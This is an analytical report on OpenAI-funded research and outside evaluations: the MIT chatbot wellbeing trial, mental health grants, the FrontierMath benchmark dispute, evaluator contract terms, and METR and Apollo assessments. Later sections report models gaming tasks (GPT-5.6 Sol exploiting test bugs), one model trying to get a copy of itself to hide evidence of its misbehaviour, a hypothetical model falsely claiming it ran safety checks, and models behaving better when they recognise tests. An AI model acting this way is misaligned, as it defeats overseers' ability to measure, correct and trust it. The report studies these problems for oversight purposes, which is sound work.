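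Three features of the design limit what the null result can rule out. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, so anyone who quit because the chatbot upset them would be missing from the results. The team took baseline measurements of dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, when some of the effect might already have occurred. The sample was also small for detecting subtle effects. With about 327 people using each version, a simple comparison of two versions would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. Meta's much larger experiment on like-minded sources could rule out effects about half that size.

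Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in a thousand, a trial of 981 people would have more than a one-in-three chance of including no cases, while OpenAI's own records would contain many. Phang and colleagues similarly urged researchers and platform owners to focus on the heaviest users, because platform-wide averages can hide what happens to them.

### What OpenAI did with the results

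OpenAI's safety researchers took from the study the idea that ChatGPT could suggest a break to people in very long sessions. They were unsure how hard to press the product team for it, according to another press report, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees said some of their colleagues doubted the study because of its size and what they saw as a lack of rigour in its design. The idea lapsed, and OpenAI returned to it only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

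Those doubts about the study were scientifically reasonable, but OpenAI's own staff had helped design it. The company could also have run its own test of the idea on far more consenting users. A break reminder is an easy precaution, and waiting for stronger evidence left heavy users without it. The academics published a worrying result about heavy use and OpenAI's own researchers took it seriously, but the episode shows how little a joint study can achieve when its findings create no duty to act.

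The relationship with MIT did continue. According to the same report, the lab later found that a newer model responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises.

### Grants of $5,000 to $100,000

In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, published on 1 December 2025, OpenAI promised up to $2 million for "independent safety and well-being research". Each grant would be between $5,000 and $100,000, according to the application page (OpenAI, 2025), so the full budget would pay for 20 projects at the maximum or 400 at the minimum. Universities may charge overheads to the grant, which leaves less for research.

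Researchers had less than three weeks to apply, and a panel of "internal researchers and experts" chose the winners. The money comes from OpenAI Group PBC, the company's business arm, not from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. In an update on 28 January 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 entries and said it had notified the successful applicants, but did not name them. It was also looking for ways to expand the work.

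OpenAI suggested nine topics, including how people in different cultures express distress, whether safeguards recognise slang, and how therapists already use AI. It wanted results such as datasets, tests and scoring guides that could inform its safety work and the wider field. None of the topics directly addresses whether heavy chatbot use harms people's wellbeing, the most troubling question the MIT trial had left open. Applicants could still propose it, since OpenAI said the list was not exhaustive, but OpenAI would decide whether to fund it. The terms don't offer researchers internal data or specify who controls publication.

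### The grantwashing argument

Within weeks, J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University and Avriel Epps of the University of California, Riverside, attacked the programme in a Tech Policy Press article, *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (2025). They use "grantwashing" to describe a company giving small sums to research that can't succeed because the company withholds the information the researchers need. They noted that OpenAI announced the programme a week after its lawyers had denied in court that the company was to blame for a California teenager's suicide.

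Matias and Epps argue that good research on mental health harms needs large samples, access to patients and support for participants at risk, all of which cost far more than OpenAI is offering. It also needs records of how people use the product, which OpenAI holds. They argue that researchers with neither the money nor the records will get inconclusive results. Those results will look like science and add to public doubt about whether the product causes harm, while OpenAI appears to politicians to be regulating itself responsibly. Matias and Epps say this happens whether or not OpenAI's leaders intend it, which makes their charge close to one of reputational cover.

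The argument about grant size is strong for any study meant to measure harm. Matias and Epps compare OpenAI's maximum grant of $100,000 with the median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024, which was $642,918. Payments to participants in the MIT trial would have used up almost all of OpenAI's largest grant, leaving little to pay for running the study or analysing it, and some of OpenAI's staff still considered the trial too small. A simple two-group trial would need about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Paying them $100 each would cost more than three times the largest grant.

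But much of the research OpenAI invited can be done with a small grant and without OpenAI's records. For well under $100,000, a researcher can interview 40 therapists, collect the slang that teenagers use for self-harm, or write a guide for judging replies to grieving people. Small grants can also pay for pilot work that helps a researcher win a larger grant elsewhere, and they can reach people whom big funders overlook.

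Small experiments can be worthwhile too. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people over time and had no co-author from an AI company. A study that split that many people evenly into two groups could detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. A study of this size can reveal a large effect or suggest who is most vulnerable, but it can't show that a product used by hundreds of millions of people is safe.

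Matias and Epps therefore overstate the problem when they say that underfunded studies "inevitably" produce inconclusive results, because that depends on what a study is trying to find out. Their warning would apply if OpenAI cited a collection of interviews, datasets and small experiments as evidence that independent scientists had examined ChatGPT's effects on mental health. The programme's terms don't prevent OpenAI from doing so.

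Their point about data is harder to answer. The 2025 platform study had already shown that OpenAI could label millions of conversations automatically, follow heavy users over time and link the labels to survey answers without staff reading the text. OpenAI could run classifiers from approved outsiders on its own servers and return only totals. Privacy is a good reason not to hand over raw conversations, particularly about mental health, but it doesn't explain why the grants don't include this kind of access. Matias and Epps add that European regulators were still deciding whether the EU's Digital Services Act would require OpenAI to give researchers data, and that the company did not have to wait for their decision.

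Matias and Epps also describe how company funding can harm researchers. In their own work, they found that bereaved families who blamed technology companies refused to talk to scientists funded by those companies. A $5,000 grant could therefore cut a researcher off from the people whose experiences matter most, and lawyers could later use it to challenge the researcher as an expert witness. These problems arise even if the money does not bias the findings towards the sponsor.

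As a precedent, Matias and Epps cite six $50,000 grants that Meta announced in 2019 for research on Instagram and wellbeing. They quote a recent court ruling that Meta's leaders were meanwhile pressing the company's own researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability". This is a serious finding about Meta but only weak evidence about OpenAI. It does show that a company can fund outside research in public while interfering with its own research in private, so its grants are not proof that it respects evidence.

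Matias and Epps want AI companies to spend 3–5% of their research budgets on independent safety science. They take the idea from Alondra Nelson, who pointed to the Human Genome Project's decision in 1990 to set aside that share for studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. A fixed share would solve the problem of scale and make funding more predictable. It would not by itself make the research independent, because a company that chose the recipients and held the data could still steer the work.

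### Whether the sponsor can stop paying

A larger programme can create a different kind of dependence. OpenAI committed $50 million in grants, computing power and model access to a consortium of 15 research institutions (*Introducing NextGenAI*, 2025). At one of them, the University of Michigan, OpenAI would provide research grants for faculty and help with high-performance computing, according to the university's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*. The university could buy the computing power from any provider, which makes it less dependent on OpenAI's systems but no less dependent on its money.

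A grant's headline total doesn't show whether the sponsor can stop paying at will, and this also applies to Facebook's 2019 funding for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Researchers whose contract guarantees the money for a fixed period can publish something that embarrasses the sponsor and still pay their staff. If the sponsor can stop at any time, they have to consider that risk before each paper, even if the sponsor never mentions it. The clause on ending payments therefore matters more to a university's independence than the size of the gift.

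### The six questions for both arrangements

| Question | Joint study with MIT | Mental health grants |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | Both teams designed the trial. OpenAI ran the platform analysis, with advice from MIT on the survey. | Researchers proposed projects. OpenAI suggested topics and chose the winners. |
| What could outsiders see and verify? | MIT's researchers helped to analyse the trial data. Other researchers can read the classifier instructions but can't rerun the platform analysis. | The terms offer no internal data. |
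| Who paid? | Phang and colleagues' acknowledgements do not say. The trial relied on OpenAI's product. | OpenAI's business arm. |
| Who could stop or alter publication? | Neither Phang and colleagues nor the joint post say. The findings on heavy use did come out. | The terms do not say. |
| Who could end the arrangement? | Neither Phang and colleagues nor the joint post say, but the trial could not have continued without ChatGPT accounts. | The terms do not say whether OpenAI can stop a grant midway. |
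| Did a finding oblige anyone to act? | Apparently not. The idea of suggesting breaks to heavy users lapsed for months. | No. OpenAI wants results that can inform its safety work but does not promise to act on them. |

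## FrontierMath: a nonprofit's benchmark paid for by OpenAI

OpenAI funded the wellbeing grants openly, so readers could allow for its interest in the results. It also paid for FrontierMath, a well-known benchmark of AI's mathematical ability, but the public did not know this for the first six weeks after the launch. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, built FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians.

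Each problem has an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number or a formula. Models can reason at length and run code before they answer. The first 300 problems fall into three tiers, from hard undergraduate mathematics to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of research problems that can take specialists weeks to solve.

Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret because AI models learn from enormous collections of text, and a model may recall a solution it has seen there instead of working it out. A high score was therefore good evidence of mathematical ability only if the model's developer had not trained it on the problems. People also had to trust whoever wrote and marked the test, and a nonprofit with no product to sell seemed a much safer choice than an AI company.

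### From the launch to the disclosure

Epoch launched FrontierMath on 7 November 2024 and reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2% of it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions.

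OpenAI's role came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the online forum LessWrong that the mathematicians had not known about it. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier.

Epoch AI soon set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions for all but a held-out set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else.

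The held-out set was less of a safeguard than it sounded. Besiroglu's first statement gave the impression that the set already existed, but Epoch later clarified that it was still "finalizing" it. OpenAI measured o3's 25% score itself, on problems it owned. When OpenAI announced the score, Epoch had not yet tested the model on problems whose answers OpenAI lacked.

### What the mathematicians knew

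The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, but these covered only the problems themselves, according to The Decoder. Most believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. The contractor who complained also described strict precautions, including a rule against discussing problems by email. These precautions were meant to keep the problems from AI companies, but OpenAI already had the answers.

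Carina Hong, then a mathematics PhD student at Stanford, said six FrontierMath contributors had told her they were unaware of OpenAI's privileged access and would have reconsidered taking part. People may be willing to help a nonprofit measure AI but not to help a company improve it, and some academics will accept lower pay from a charity than from a large business.

The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI didn't disclose OpenAI's involvement sooner. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose it publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch acknowledged that it could have told contributors from the start that an AI company was sponsoring the work. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that it had told only those who explicitly asked.

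### The unwritten promise

*Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in AI, recounts that OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Critics urged Epoch to get the promise in writing. One contributor replied that this wouldn't be very reassuring either, because outsiders still couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it. A written promise would at least have made a breach easier to pursue if an employee later revealed one.

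The promise was also narrower than it might appear, because a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Its engineers could build a model in 20 different ways, run each version on the problems and keep whichever scores best. No model would have learned an answer, but the engineers would have used the benchmark to guide their work, which a rival without the problems can't do. If they did this often enough, the final score could also overstate the model's ability, because they would have chosen the model partly for doing well on those particular problems.

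Nat McAleese of OpenAI responded that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. There was also little time to do so, since work on the problems had begun only a few months before the announcement. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%

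Epoch published that test on 18 April 2025, days after OpenAI released o3 to the public. The model scored about 10%. Several innocent reasons could explain the gap, although it looked damning.

OpenAI had probably tested a more powerful version than the one it released. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, had said in the December livestream that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering. A company can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by running many attempts and picking the most common answer. The model that went on sale used less computing power. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different benchmark and had tested o3 before its release, also found that the public version was a different model.

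The software used to run the model may have differed too. Epoch uses its own program, which gives models tools and limits how much text they can produce, and OpenAI may have used a better one. A later Epoch test shows that the software can change which problems a model solves even when the score stays the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems through its ordinary web app and six through Epoch's program, but it solved eight different problems across the two runs.

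Finally, Epoch thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas its own test used 290. This probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the smaller set means about 45 correct answers, and if all of those problems were also in the larger set, those answers alone would give a score of about 16%.

The results OpenAI published in December included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's reprint of a TechCrunch report. But people remembered the 25% score, and customers could not buy the version of o3 that had achieved it. In Epoch's own measurements, the highest average any model had reached by September 2025 was GPT-5's 24.83%, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

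### Dependence, but no evidence of cheating

The dispute established that Epoch depended on OpenAI in ways it had not disclosed. OpenAI paid for the work, owned the problems, had most of the answers and decided when the public could learn of its involvement. It also gained reputational cover, because people who saw the o3 announcement had reason to think that the model had passed an independent nonprofit's secret test. OpenAI had in fact run the test itself.

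Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or faked a score. Epoch's 10% result doesn't show either, because the two tests differed so much. Some later evidence points the other way. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 test problems, with solutions, and Epoch held out the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems (25%) and three of the other 28 (11%). Memorised answers would tend to produce the opposite pattern, but the numbers are tiny and the held-out problems may have been easier. The result also isn't direct evidence about o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had tested on other problems.

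Epoch also deserves credit for publishing the 10% score within days of a product launch, even though it embarrassed its sponsor. OpenAI had no veto over scores, and the contract had restricted what Epoch could say about the relationship but not about the models.

Epoch's defence of the partnership itself is reasonable. Hundreds of original research problems cost a lot to produce, and Epoch had approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI, which also contributed technical expertise. Without OpenAI's money, the benchmark might have been much smaller or might not have existed. But the need for money doesn't explain why OpenAI had to have the answers, since a sponsor can fund a benchmark without them.

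### Epoch's new rules

In its January clarification, Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to make both public. In June 2025, Sevilla admitted that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by charging any company a fee to use them. He was also wary of testing models before release, because non-disclosure agreements might stop Epoch from sharing what it learned.

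These promises came too late for Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned. Tier 4 appeared the following month, and OpenAI was again the only company with access. The terms were somewhat better because Epoch held out about 42% of the test problems instead of a sixth, and withheld the problems as well as the solutions. OpenAI had the problems in the earlier held-out set, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

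Epoch has kept its promise to be open about the funding. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, discloses that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and still has exclusive access to part of it.

Other companies' models take the test without that advantage. When Epoch tested a Google research system on Tier 4, its staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's developers did not see the problems or watch the system work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48, a record at the time. Google set no limit on how much computing the system could use, so its score isn't directly comparable with scores from different set-ups, even though the test was blind.

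### Errors in the answer key, and scores in late 2026

FrontierMath also contained mistakes, a more ordinary flaw that affected every company's scores. In 2026 OpenAI found more of them than it had expected, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch then had two AI models look for suspect problems and asked mathematicians to review those problems. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

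An error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, so scores from before June 2026 are not comparable with later ones. The errors probably went uncorrected for longer because the problems were secret. Secrecy prevents companies that haven't seen the problems from training on them, but it also prevents outside mathematicians from correcting them, and OpenAI was the only company that could compare its models' answers with the key.

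FrontierMath no longer separates the best models very well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new model scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. The same table gives 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI again published the headline figure itself, using each model's best result at any level of effort. But Anthropic never had access to the problems, so privileged access can't be the main reason scores are now so high. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch has declared Tier 4 saturated. Epoch had once suggested that some of these problems might remain beyond AI for decades.

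Epoch's newer tests avoid the dispute over the answer key by using problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 open questions from a catalogue of problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the others solved none. A sponsor can't have the answers to such a test in advance, and anyone with the software can check a successful proof. Companies with money and early notice could still gain an advantage by preparing their models for these particular problems.

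### The six questions

FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, so even an independent version would have tested little beyond OpenAI's claims about performance.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems and later a harder tier. Epoch and its mathematicians wrote them. |
| What could outsiders see and verify? | Epoch had every problem and answer and could test public models itself. It could not check whether OpenAI had kept its promise about training. |
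| Who paid? | OpenAI, after the investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. |
| Who could stop or alter publication? | Epoch could publish any model's score. It needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the funding publicly or to share the commissioned problems. |
| Who could end the arrangement? | Epoch's clarification does not say. OpenAI's ownership of the original 300 problems gave it a strong position in any dispute. |
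| Did a finding oblige anyone to act? | No. The dispute led Epoch to change its own policies, but Epoch announced no new duties for OpenAI. |

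## OpenAI's contract terms for outside evaluators

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid for FrontierMath, and the public learned the terms only after a dispute. Ten months later, on 19 November 2025, OpenAI posted *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which includes excerpts from its contracts with outsiders who test its models for dangerous abilities before deployment.

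OpenAI describes three kinds of work by outside evaluators. Some run their own tests on an early version of a model, and others review the methods behind OpenAI's tests. Panels of specialists try out a model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. OpenAI uses their answers in its assessment and reports them in its system cards.

The excerpts seem to come from at least two different contracts. Two passages call the evaluator a "Supplier". A third calls it a "Researcher" or "Receiving Party" and has more generous terms. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative and does not explain who signs which version, so this section treats them separately as the supplier terms and the researcher terms.

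### A serious fault in a model that OpenAI never releases

Suppose a small nonprofit, Tern, starts testing an early version of an OpenAI model on 2 March 2026. It soon finds that the model often tells users it has run safety checks when it hasn't. Tern is free to report this to OpenAI and does so. OpenAI then abandons that version.

**Written approval.** Tern wants to publish a warning because other companies' models may have the same fault. The supplier terms let Tern use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. This requirement covers "any publication or disclosure", so Tern would also need approval for a conference talk or an email to a journalist. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit its reasons for refusing or set a deadline for its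 answer.

**The evaluator's own work.** The supplier terms class Tern's work product, including its scores and its description of the fault, as OpenAI's confidential information. Without OpenAI's permission, Tern can't share the finding with another evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute or a rival company whose model might have the same problem. The researcher terms let an evaluator disclose what a law or court order requires, but it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This exception would not cover a voluntary tip to a regulator, although a whistleblower law might protect Tern in some places.

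Tern would also struggle to explain its silence, because the supplier terms make the contract itself confidential. Tern could point to the excerpts that OpenAI has published, since public information is exempt, but it would need permission to confirm that its own contract contains the same clauses.

**Outputs of unreleased models.** OpenAI separately classes as confidential everything an unreleased model produces and anything an evaluator discovers by using it. "Unreleased" includes snapshots, the copies of a model that a company saves during development. The restriction depends on whether the model is public on the day Tern proposes to publish. This version never will be, so under the supplier terms waiting doesn't help. The worse a fault is, the more likely OpenAI is to shelve the version that has it, and the less likely the public is to hear about it. Keeping such a fault secret does less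 harm than hiding one in a product people use, but OpenAI's staff might still be using the shelved version, and other developers would miss the warning.

Under the researcher terms, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, so Tern could publish in March 2028. The finding would be out of date by then, given that OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months.

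Trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets, which broadly means information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. OpenAI could plausibly claim this for details of how it trained the model. The claim would be harder to make for the bare fact that the model lied about safety checks, but a small nonprofit might not want to argue this in court. It's also unclear how the two-year limit applies to a fault that Tern discovered itself, since OpenAI never "disclosed" it. The published supplier terms have no time limit.

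OpenAI offers all its evaluators compensation, either money or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the results. Tern would therefore get its full fee even if OpenAI disliked its findings. Some evaluators decline the money. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use a significant amount of free model access for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

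### If OpenAI releases the faulty version

If OpenAI releases the same version on 1 May without fixing the fault, Tern can then publish its results without approval under the researcher terms, as long as the publication is non-commercial. It still can't warn anyone before 1 May unless OpenAI agrees, so the warning comes after people have started using the model. Under the supplier terms, the model no longer counts as unreleased, but Tern's work product remains confidential and its text still needs approval.

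Small changes to the model could also matter. If OpenAI trained it for another week before release, Tern's March results would come from a version the public never got, and Tern would have to repeat its tests on the public version. It could do that as an ordinary customer, much as METR has tested models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without their involvement. But Tern couldn't repeat tests that depended on a helpful-only model or the chain of thought, and anything OpenAI had told it about the cause of the fault would stay confidential.

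### How OpenAI has used its right of approval

METR had even less freedom in its early work with OpenAI. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots under NDA, with no right to disclose its findings to anyone outside the labs, and asked people not to call them audits. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now lists 12 evaluation reports that METR produced in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, nine of which cover at least one OpenAI model.

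Three of these reports, on GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, include a note on independence that says OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Lawyers might reasonably check for trade secrets, but a communications team also protects the company's reputation.

For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a METR employee later listed what METR had taken out. Sato wrote in an online comment that METR had redacted:

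- details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", a set of questions METR had put to OpenAI
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August

Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. But the checklist was an important part of the evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers had made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Readers of the report could not see the full questions and answers.

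METR published more about the checklist in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same day as OpenAI's contract excerpts. Among other things, OpenAI had assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

According to a footnote in the same report, METR had an "informal understanding" that the approval clause was there so OpenAI could check for confidential material, not approve conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR was relying on an understanding that OpenAI had not put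 in the contract, as was also the case with OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on FrontierMath.

METR still supports this kind of work because it regards the evaluations as a useful way to try out methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. That is a fair defence of the research, and METR has been unusually frank about its limits. OpenAI is less careful. Its post presents outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and build trust, and cites METR's GPT-5 report as an example of published work, but leaves out METR's warning.

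Secrecy also affects how METR works internally. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can question the work before OpenAI reviews it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

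METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows how much an evaluator may have to rely on the company even with fairly good access. OpenAI provided:

- the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, meaning one without the usual safeguards
- a version with its raw chain of thought visible
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for outside assessors
- updated answers to questions from an earlier METR study of risks inside AI companies

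METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. To estimate it, METR gives a model many software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate by task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

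The trouble was that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods that a task didn't allow. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model it had tested with the same software. How to score those attempts made an enormous difference to the result:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
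| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

As a simplified example, suppose a model attempts five tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on two and fails one. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 40%, so its time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the horizon must be well above 16 hours. Leaving out the two attempts where it cheated gives a rate of 67%, but from only three tasks.

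The real test had the same problem with its longest tasks. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of them, so the middle estimate has a very wide range, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, therefore depends on extending the curve far beyond anything METR had tested.

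Cheating had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR confirmed it in 14 of 385 attempts on its two main task sets, and counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure seems right for judging how much useful work the model can do. But it may underestimate a model that cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, and in a test for dangerous abilities, an underestimate is more worrying than an overestimate.

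METR therefore based its conclusion largely on other evidence. Benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend in AI progress, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Because OpenAI had supplied some of the evidence privately, it could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion like this.

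OpenAI did let METR publish some embarrassing material. The report describes the cheating and mentions internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of its misbehaviour. METR could have measured the cheating again on the public model, but it could hardly have learned about the internal incidents without OpenAI. The fact that the report includes them is good evidence that OpenAI's staff didn't just delete bad news. It is weaker evidence about what they would do with a report concluding that a model was too dangerous to release, because none of METR's published reports on OpenAI models since GPT-5 reached that conclusion.

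### The review of gpt-oss

Outside reviewers can influence a company's decision by reviewing its methods, without running any tests themselves. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI tried to retrain it for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could raise the model to the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. These experiments needed more computing power and expertise than most evaluators have, so OpenAI asked METR and others to criticise its methods instead.

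OpenAI let reviewers suggest only extra tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, and only if these were relevant to catastrophic risk and OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered ways to reduce the risks. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

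METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR's table lists eight, apparently because METR considered one only partly addressed. Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find errors in laboratory procedures, and added similar problems to the retraining data. METR had focused on this test. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so the ProtocolQA result could decide whether OpenAI rated a model as highly dangerous.

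OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, to publish clear criteria for rating a model "High". It replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

During its publication review, OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison of OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential. METR had included the comparison to show how OpenAI responded to the recommendation. METR called the removal a material edit, though it said its conclusions stayed the same. Keeping drafts private is normal, and authors share more with reviewers they trust to do so. But the edit removed evidence about how OpenAI had handled METR's most important unresolved request, and readers know about the edit only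 because METR disclosed it.

### Too little time to test

The published excerpts don't guarantee evaluators any minimum time. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks in November 2025. METR got an early version on 4 November and another on the 7th, and learned on the 11th that the second was final. On the 12th, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR collected the report's results after this warning, except those it labelled as coming from the early version, and sent OpenAI a draft on the 14th.

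Outside evaluators had even less time with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week. They also note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed.

This affected what the two evaluators could conclude. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes their preliminary findings, written "on fairly short notice". Apollo found no strategic deception in its tests, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. But the model explicitly recognised in 58% of cases that it was being tested, up from 22% for an earlier Claude model. Apollo could not rule out that this recognition was part of the reason for the model's good behaviour.

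### Apollo's case for white-box access

More time wouldn't necessarily have solved that problem. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that evaluators can no longer judge deception from a model's behaviour alone. A deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently after release.

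Apollo's best evidence comes from its work with OpenAI on o3. When researchers removed o3's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Both experiments required editing the model's chain of thought, which evaluators can't do with ordinary black-box access.

Reading the chain of thought is not enough either, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic examined the internal states of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of this unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its awareness in 0.8%. An outside evaluator who could only read the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

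Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the ability to retrain the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to internal states. It also wants them to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, if the company can do so. More generally, Apollo wants outside evaluators to get every kind of access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it.

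Apollo does this kind of testing for AI companies, so it has an interest in getting more access. The o3 experiment doesn't show how well evaluators can read a model's internal states. Suppressing one internal signal may also change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. But these methods don't have to be perfect to justify equal access. If a company needs them before it trusts its own results, outsiders have the same reason to want them.

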